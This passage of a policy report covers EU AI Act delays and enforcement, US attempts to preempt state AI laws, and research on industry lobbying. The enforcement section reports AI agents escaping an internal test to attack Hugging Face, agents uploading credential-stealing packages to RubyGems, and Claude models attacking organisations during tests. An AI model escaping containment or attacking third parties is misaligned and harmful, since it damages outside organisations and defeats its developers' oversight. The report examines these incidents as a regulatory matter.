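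On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The AI part became law in eight months, which is quick by Brussels standards. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that the EU published it on 24 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. It took effect on 27 July. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, respectively.

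The law also makes changes that industry probably did not seek. From December 2026 it bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compared the package with companies' lobbying papers. Seven of the eight changes it examined closely matched industry positions, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). Most of these matches are weak evidence about the AI Act, because the package also rewrote privacy law. As with Hochul's rewrite in New York, a match does not prove that lobbying caused the change. The two organisations also found that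 Google, Microsoft and Meta had met far-right groups in Parliament more often before the proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*. The far-right groups had already expressed support for deregulation, so the companies may have been organising votes they already expected to get.

The Trump administration was pushing in the same direction. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and in April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft Code. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went to Brussels and linked lower steel tariffs to softer digital rules. The Commission had published the Omnibus five days earlier, so his visit did not prompt the proposal, but officials already knew what the administration wanted.

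### How much the late standards explain

The high-risk rules are general. For example, they require "appropriate" accuracy. The EU relied on technical standards to explain what a company should measure and record, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching rule. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules.

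The second recital of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives as its justification that late standards and late national arrangements had made compliance harder than expected. The European Commission had proposed starting the duties once standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which give companies certainty and remove any advantage from further delay in the standards committees.

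The standards were late, and without them companies would have had to guess what regulators expected. Politicians would also rather blame a committee for a delay than admit that they gave in to lobbyists. But the problem with the standards was real enough to make a delay acceptable even to governments that supported the Act.

The timing fits the official explanation less well. The standards bodies had already missed their deadline when the Commission's spokesman ruled out a pause in July 2025. Over the next four months they fell further behind, but pressure from companies, Draghi and Washington also grew. The Commission could also have written "common specifications" itself, which the Act allows when standards are late. And missing standards cannot explain why the Omnibus weakened a duty to train staff in using AI. Companies previously had to ensure that staff knew enough, and now they only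 have to support such training.

The late standards probably contributed as much to the delay as lobbying did, because the Commission had rejected the competitiveness argument in July, when companies used it to seek a delay of the whole Act. The two causes partly overlap, since companies supply many of the experts who write the standards. Birhane and colleagues cite investigations that found the industry had outsized influence over the standards, but this isn't evidence that companies slowed the work on purpose.

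There is less evidence that understaffing mattered. The recital describes authorities that did not exist in time, which is a different problem from having too few employees. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports a parliamentary answer that the AI Office employed more than 140 people in 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit. That is few people to supervise the world's leading developers, but the EU did not delay the rules this office enforces.

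### Why the duties on general-purpose models kept their dates

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Original start | August 2026, or August 2027 inside regulated products | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Start after the Omnibus | December 2027, or August 2028 inside regulated products | Unchanged |
| Detailed guidance | Technical standards, still unfinished | Code of Practice, finished in July 2025 |
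| Main enforcer | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
| Who must comply | Developers and users of such systems across the economy | Dozens of model developers |

The companies that wanted to stop the clock asked for both sets of duties to be delayed, and several reasons help explain why the outcomes differed. The duties on general-purpose models had already applied for three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Suspending them would have released developers from rules they had publicly agreed to follow. Nobody could complain that guidance was missing, because the Code existed. The Commission also did not have to wait for 27 governments to appoint regulators.

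Developers also already had a grace period. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office would help them comply during the first year, and its enforcement powers would begin only in August 2026. A few of the largest signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had published safety frameworks before the Code, so they had less to gain from a delay than a manufacturer facing unfamiliar paperwork. Fear of newer models may have strengthened support for the duties in 2026, but it does not explain why the Commission left those duties unchanged in November 2025.

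This comparison suggests that unfinished preparations helped delay the high-risk rules. It can't prove this, because the two sets of rules also differed in cost and in how many companies they affected.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, access models and order developers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A hypothetical developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while SB 53 allows $1 million per violation. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Commission, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* notes that the Commission has opened channels for complaints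 and whistleblowers.

The AI Office sent its first information requests within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, because his firm represents model developers and 29 August was a Saturday. In one set of requests, the Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had published no proper summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office.

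In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. About 1,200 agents were involved, and some 700 joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a Commission spokesman said in September that it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, and that the Commission was building secure facilities to test models itself.

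Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally applies to models that a company has put on the EU market and exempts research. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way.

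Even if the Act applies, developers have to report only "serious" incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that legislators defined this term before they added rules for models, and never adapted the definition. The definition covers death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure, and lawyers usually take "property" to mean physical objects, so the Act, read literally, may not have required a report.

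The Commission's guidelines and the Code fill this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither can bind a court. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal passwords and other credentials. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the omission. The wider reading is more sensible, since regulators need to hear about a model that attacks other companies before it causes physical damage. Writing it into the Act would be safer than leaving it to guidelines that a developer could challenge.

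Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, acknowledged in November that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and she believed that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

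By early December the Commission had not announced any fines under the new powers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that officials planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January, and might treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it was studying the companies' replies. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so the Commission has to consider how he would respond.

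## Washington: the attempt to override state laws

The United States has no national counterpart to the European Union's AI law, and since 2025 the Trump administration and much of the technology industry have tried to stop states from applying their own. Under the US Constitution, an act of Congress overrides conflicting state laws, and so does a rule that a federal agency makes with powers Congress gave it. A president cannot cancel a state law by himself. The campaign began with two proposals that Congress could have made binding on the states. When both failed, the administration turned to orders and statements that did not bind them.

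### Two failures in Congress

The first ban, which House Republicans put in the 2025 budget bill, would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. They chose the budget bill because the Senate can pass it with a simple majority, through a procedure called reconciliation, instead of the 60 votes most bills need. But reconciliation is reserved for measures that affect federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws does not obviously affect either. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore tied the ban to federal broadband grants.

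The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, traced how the wording changed. The House exempted criminal laws from the ban, but Cruz dropped this exemption. His first version mentioned the grants only in passing and would have bound every state, including those that refused the money. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, raised concerns, Cruz tied enforcement more closely to the grants. The budget bill added $500 million to the broadband programme (BEAD), but the think tank believed the new wording probably put the programme's full $42.5 billion at risk. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, opponents also warned that the ban was broad enough to block lawsuits by people whom an AI system had injured or defrauded.

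On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the ban. Cruz voted for it too once he had lost, so the margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Blackburn later led her own proposal to override state laws while protecting children, creators and conservative speech, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). She was evidently willing to accept preemption if Congress replaced the state laws with federal ones.

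That autumn, supporters tried to attach a ban on state AI laws to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and members dislike voting against. S&P Global (2025) reported that Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed a moratorium. Lawmakers left the ban out of the bill.

### What the administration did without Congress

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with federal policy and to withhold "non-deployment" BEAD money from states with such laws. This money is broadly what a state has left after paying to build its broadband networks.

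An executive order binds federal officials, not states. The task force can sue, but only a judge can block a state law. The task force also has a weak basis for claiming preemption because Congress has passed no frontier AI law for the state laws to conflict with, so the Justice Department argued equal protection instead in the Colorado case. Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, wrote that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*).

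The funding threat could hurt a state sooner, since the Commerce Department can withhold money without first winning a lawsuit. But Congress set the terms of the broadband programme, and a state could argue that the president has no power to add new ones. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

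On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, a list of requests to Congress with no legal force. The administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, along with zoning powers and rules on their own use of AI. According to Lennett, the main protections offered in return covered children, scams, energy costs and digital copies of people's voices and faces, not the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. The administration opposed any new federal body to regulate AI and preferred industry-led standards.

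The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then tried to supply the conflicting federal rule that the task force lacked, using Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In a policy statement proposed on 1 July 2026, the commission argued that customers expect an AI system to answer as accurately as it can, so a company that adjusts the answers for an undisclosed purpose may be deceiving them. If a state law requires such an adjustment, the commission argued, the company cannot obey both laws, and federal law overrides the state law. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI Act as an example, although Governor Polis had signed its replacement seven weeks earlier.

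Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the commission framed the statement as guidance, not a rule. Guidance tells companies how an agency intends to enforce the law, but courts do not have to agree with it. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) told the commission that it could not preempt laws Congress had left alone, and that letting officials decide which AI outputs are accurate would violate the First Amendment. The commission's argument also depends on the company hiding its purpose, but a company that told customers about the adjustment could often satisfy both laws.

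The FTC's theory would have little effect on SB 53 or the RAISE Act even if a court accepted it, because neither requires developers to change their models' answers. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

### Utah and Connecticut

The White House had more success with a letter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House who once worked at Google, introduced HB 286 in 2026. The bill largely matched SB 53 in its thresholds, safety plans, 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and right for whistleblowers to sue. It also required child protection plans for popular chatbots.

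On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate, Kirk Cullimore Jr., that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill had the unanimous support of a House committee but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) says that Fiefia withdrew it. The letter had no legal force, but Republican senators who backed the bill would have been defying a president of their own party over a measure few voters had heard of. Fiefia's own voters didn't punish him, and in June he challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

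Connecticut passed a broad AI law, SB 5, the same spring. The trade association CCIA opposed the bill at a hearing in March. On 7 May it asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto the bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lamont signed it anyway, although he had threatened to veto a similar 2024 bill.

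The two bills differed, so the comparison is rough, but party loyalty probably explains much of the contrast. The White House could hurt Utah's Republicans politically if they opposed it. It had no such power over a Democratic governor, so CCIA had to rely on persuasion.

### CCIA's $600 billion

CCIA's main argument was that differing state laws cost too much. In November 2025, while Congress was considering the defence bill, CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. Of this, $39 billion would come from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from extra tax revenue.

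For the contracts, Wagener started with the $126 billion the government spent on professional services in 2024, or about $1.3 trillion over ten years. He used CCIA's own finding that workers who use AI are 15 per cent more productive. He then assumed that uniform rules would increase AI adoption by 20 per cent, multiplied the two percentages to get a 3 per cent gain, and assumed that contractors would pass all of it on in lower prices. This gave a saving of $39 billion, which is 3 per cent of $1.3 trillion.

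The multiplication is right only if a 20 per cent increase means that 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If 40 in 100 already use it, a 20 per cent increase would add eight, which would raise productivity by 1.2 per cent and save $15.6 billion.

The tax figure has a much larger problem, because it credits preemption with all the growth expected from AI. Wagener took a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will make the US economy 1.5 per cent larger by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. The government usually collects 17.3 per cent of national output, which gives $114 billion in extra revenue in 2035 and $561 billion over the decade. Attributing all of this revenue to preemption assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. Wagener's own text claims only that state laws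 would push "most" of the benefits beyond 2035.

If state laws prevented a tenth of the gain, the tax figure would fall to $56 billion, but CCIA gives no evidence for that share or any other. In another version of the analysis, Wagener put total savings at up to $269 billion, less than half as much, even though his figure for contracts was higher.

The estimate also leaves out any benefit from the state laws, such as the fraud or accidents they might prevent, and the cost of complying with whatever federal law replaced them. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It predicted that each future law would conflict with at least one other state's, but did not name two laws that conflict.

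### Is there a patchwork?

Companies have better arguments than this estimate. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, gave one at a conference in Washington on 1 December 2026. He said that some online safety laws require a service to check its users' ages, while others restrict the personal information it would need to do so. A company can struggle to obey both. He added that small businesses suffer most from inconsistent rules and might leave some states. In a survey that Crenshaw cites for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 65 per cent of small businesses worried about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws, though the survey did not measure that cost.

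Frontier developers face a much simpler situation, because only three states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws written specifically for them. California's and New York's laws are nearly the same, and a developer that always meets New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents also meets California's. Differences between state laws are a nuisance for a company with billions in revenue, but they make compliance impossible only when the laws contradict each other. Small businesses are exempt from most of these duties.

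Supporters of state laws say companies are comparing the present situation with a national law that does not exist. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* describes the real alternative to state law as "essentially zero enduring federal AI law". Butler adds that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws. At the December conference, Fiefia made the traditional case for federalism, which is that states can try different rules and Congress can copy the ones that work.

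But he also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is a large concession, because his own bill is mainly about those risks. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is as dangerous to Ohio as to Utah, and one competent national regulator could deal with it better than 50 state offices. The states' case for regulating frontier models therefore rests mostly on Congress's failure to do so, and it would no longer hold if Congress passed a strong enough law.

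### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

On 4 June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from applying laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire outside auditors, or face fines of up to $1 million a day.

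*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and "preempt" others, such as a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft did not make this distinction. State laws in both groups would stop applying. The only difference was that a similar federal duty would replace the "federalized" laws, and state attorneys general could help enforce it.

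Some technology trade groups, including the Business Software Alliance, supported the draft, while labour and consumer groups criticised the preemption. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Later that month 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They expected companies to use it in court against state laws it was not meant to affect. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that it did not justify preempting the states. The draft's federal duties also faced resistance, as the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies (Axios, 2026, *What's inside the House draft bill to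 regulate AI*).

The draft might have had to pass through eight House committees as a single bill, so the sponsors split it up (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They introduced the frontier safety part on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with three sponsors from each party. The table shows how the preemption clause changed from June to November.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
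|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Those that specifically regulate how models are developed | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Only those weaker than the bill |
| Stricter state frontier laws | Displaced | Displaced | Kept |
| End date | After three years | None | Not announced |

### What Section 9(b) would do

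The July clause, Section 9(b), covers fewer subjects than the June draft, and the bill expressly preserves general laws, rules for companies that only use AI, protections for minors and rules on a state's own purchases. But the three areas the clause covers are the core of every state frontier law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

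The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not define "new", which leaves room for argument. California could claim that SB 53's duties are not new because developers already follow them. A developer would answer that the clause forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them.

The bill is also unclear about how far the clause reaches. Most of the federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the bill's definition of incident reporting refers to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting this to frontier models. The bill might therefore override a state rule requiring a small company to report dangerous failures of its medical AI, even though federal law would not require such a report. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), whose president Brad Carson also leads the election network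 Public First, raised this kind of risk in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

ARI also objected to the bill's timing. States would lose their powers as soon as the president signed it, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the market for independent auditors could take even longer to develop. During the gap, a developer might not have to give anyone a safety plan. Congress could easily fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties began.

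On paper the federal duties were stronger than the state ones. A developer would have to report any theft of a model's weights, whereas California and New York require a report only if someone dies or is injured. Whether the main duties applied would depend mainly on how much a company spends on AI, with only a low revenue test, so they would cover the well-funded developers with few sales that New York's law mostly exempts. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that neither state has. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, endorsed the new bill after the sponsors narrowed the preemption.

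Putting all of this in one place still posed a risk to durable oversight. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the minimum standards for safety frameworks. That official could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law. State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties, but if a future administration wrote weak standards, those would be all they could enforce. Under the July text, state legislatures could not add stronger ones, and the clause barring them had no end date that would make Congress reconsider it.

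### The move to a floor

Trahan changed this part of the bargain on 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won both houses. In her new outline, she proposes floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues report that she also wants broader incident reporting and may go ahead without Obernolte. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

Congress will need to say who decides whether a state law is more protective, and how. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than the 15 days in the June draft, but the FRONTIER Act is stricter about stolen weights. If courts compared the laws as a whole, they could find either one more protective. If they compared them provision by provision, New York's deadline might survive for some incidents while federal law governed the rest. Developers would then have to follow a mix of state and federal rules,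 which they say they want preemption to prevent.

Schruers said on 1 December that the goal was a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake. A federal floor doesn't guarantee harmony, since any state could still go further. At the same conference Butler proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any remaining direct conflicts. States would then have less reason to add their own rules, and companies would get something close to a national standard, though a strict one. That offer would test the industry's claim that its objection is to a patchwork of state laws. The July bill would have given the industry uniform rules on frontier safety, but CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of it.

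### The votes in the new Congress

In September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. If Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act when its term ends in early January, the bill will have to be reintroduced.

In the new House, Democrats could pass Trahan's version without Republican votes if they all agreed, but in June several did not. In the Senate, they would need four Republicans to end debate. Trump, who has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, could then veto the bill. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

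Republicans will not have a majority in either house, so they will no longer be able to attach a moratorium to a budget bill and pass it by simple majority. Broad preemption would need Democratic votes, and after the reaction to the June draft, few Democrats are likely to provide them without strong federal duties in return. Trump can still use the task force, the broadband money and letters like the one to Utah, so the greater danger to state laws in 2027 comes from the courts and from pressure on Republican legislatures.

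Of the three speakers at the December conference, Fiefia and Butler doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. Schruers expected some progress toward one but questioned how much it would cover. Fiefia, now a senator-elect, plans to reintroduce his bill in the Utah legislature in the coming session.

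## Which methods and arguments worked

Opponents of AI regulation blocked SB 1047 in California and HB 286 in Utah, weakened New York's RAISE Act, and delayed the EU's rules for high-risk systems. They also won when Colorado replaced its act before it took effect. Supporters won when laws such as SB 53 came into force and when Congress refused to override state laws.

The size of a win depends on what the outcome is compared with. New York's final act was a defeat for supporters compared with the bill the legislature passed, but a gain compared with no law. Sponsors may also ask for more than they expect to get, so counting deleted clauses can exaggerate what lobbying achieved.

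### Why a veto message is weak evidence

A governor writes a veto message after making the decision, for an audience of legislators, donors and voters. By then, lobbyists have supplied many respectable reasons for a veto, and the governor can choose whichever is easiest to defend. An argument may therefore appear in the message because it persuaded the governor, or because it helped justify a decision made on other grounds.

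An official's later decisions on the same issue can help show which arguments decided an earlier one. Newsom's objection to singling out the largest models probably didn't decide his veto, since he later signed SB 53, which also singled them out. His complaint about stringent standards is more likely to have mattered. In Colorado, Polis signed the bill even though he endorsed many of the critics' arguments in his signing statement.

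Federal agencies also cite arguments they do not act on. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Agencies left the binding text unchanged in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. Governors need such a record less, but they can also gain by showing that they listened.

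### What researchers have found about methods

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts who included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

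Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, which means influencing what problems and solutions officials discuss. A company can do this by holding workshops on AI risk, or by publishing a safety policy that legislators then treat as the natural model for a law. Experts named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in 10. In 9, they named control of information, which is possible because companies know far more about their models than officials do.

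Only four of the experts interviewed named donations and gifts as important. That number would probably be higher today, because the interviews took place more than a year before Leading the Future began raising money. One expert mentioned Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates, which many elected officials had taken to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

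Another expert thought the largest influence came from an apparent industry consensus, to which governments often defer. If so, Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may have helped partly by showing that the industry was divided.

These counts show what experts believe, but they don't measure what changed a law. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that protect large companies from competition, a concern that came up in only three interviews.

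Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of influence, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Of these articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had compiled on capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025.

The choice of articles greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers collected but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. Reporters seldom see private meetings, so the low figure does not mean lobbying was rare. The list is also very broad, as it includes breaches of copyright and privacy law, which may be serious but are not attempts to change a bill.

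Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and entirely different ones for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The study is therefore more useful as a list of mechanisms than as a measure of how often companies use them, and it does not show which ones changed policy.

It also counted the arguments used with these methods. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, complaints about red tape in 15, competitiveness in 12 and inconsistent rules in seven. But how often an argument appeared is a poor guide to its effect. Complaints about inconsistent rules appeared less than half as often as the innovation claim, yet Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act gave the industry the consistency it had asked for.

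### Who brings evidence to regulators

One theory of capture is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. To test this, Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited between nine and ten. Civil-society groups cited almost as many as universities. Businesses relied mostly on websites and cited 83 per cent fewer research articles. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to their associations.

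The study's "businesses" include every kind of company that commented, not only AI developers, and its "websites" range from news stories to detailed technical reports. The study also did not measure whether any comment changed a rule. Earlier research on other federal rules, by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence. If that is also true of AI, businesses do not owe their influence to better-documented comments.

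Tran and colleagues see a conflict between these thin citations and the industry's calls for "evidence-based" policy. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to such calls for a different reason, arguing that companies control much of the evidence and release it selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. A government that waits for proof of danger before requiring disclosure may therefore never get that proof, because it would learn of the danger through disclosure.

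The paper compares a 2024 letter against SB 1047, from Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, with 1965 testimony in which a doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. It also objects that five of the 17 authors of a 2024 article calling for evidence-based policy had company ties that the article did not list. One of the five was Fei-Fei Li, who helped lead California's working group. The publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the affiliations.

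This historical comparison is weaker than the point about disclosure, because tobacco and fossil fuels are famous cases in which the doubters were wrong. Cases in which officials waited and the feared harm never came get little attention. The 2024 article's call for strong evidence also applied only to "highly committal" policy, a term that fits a ban on release more naturally than a duty to publish a safety plan.

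The demand for evidence did not permanently block regulation in California. But Wiener dropped audits from SB 53 that would have supplied some of the evidence critics said was missing.

### Tests on legislators and voters

It is hard to separate the effect of a company's argument from the effects of its money and reputation. Experiments can do this by randomly assigning people different arguments. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email nearly all state legislators, about 7,300 people. Each was randomly assigned one of six messages. Some told a story about AI, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control message only introduced the think tank.

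In 2021, expert information increased legislators' engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control message, and stories increased it by 34 per cent (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The stories covered subjects such as growing competition with China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error. Legislators in both parties engaged as much with ethical messages as with economic ones, so the industry's favourite themes interested them no more than its critics' themes did.

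But "engagement" meant clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar. A legislator could engage with material about China and still vote for a safety bill. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT was released, when few legislators had heard from AI lobbyists.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, a follow-up by the same researchers, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines a survey of legislative offices with studies of AI laws enacted in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Early bills won votes from both parties when their sponsors relied on academics and avoided linking AI to issues that already divided the parties. Agreement became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and sponsors proposed stronger rules. Only 129 offices answered the survey, about 2 per cent of those asked. Because the researchers studied only bills that passed, they could not check whether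 failed bills had used the same tactics.

Adam Zelizer ran an experiment that came closer to real decisions, though it was not about AI. He told the Niskanen Center that he had briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills, chosen at random, to see whether information changed their positions. According to the think tank's summary of the research, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues. This might help a sponsor who has worked in technology, such as Bores or Fiefia, but it might equally help a lobbyist who wins over the one member others trust on technology.

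*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures public preferences by asking people to choose between two imaginary AI regulations. The regulations differ in whether they aim at safety or innovation, whether government or technology firms write them, and whether they are national or international. This design can show what people want from a regulation, but because participants hear no arguments, it cannot show whether arguments about China or a regulatory patchwork change their minds.

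None of these experiments recorded a vote on an AI bill. The only evidence about the arguments politicians actually heard in fights over such bills is what happened afterwards.

### The opponents' arguments

| Argument | Where opponents used it | What followed | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
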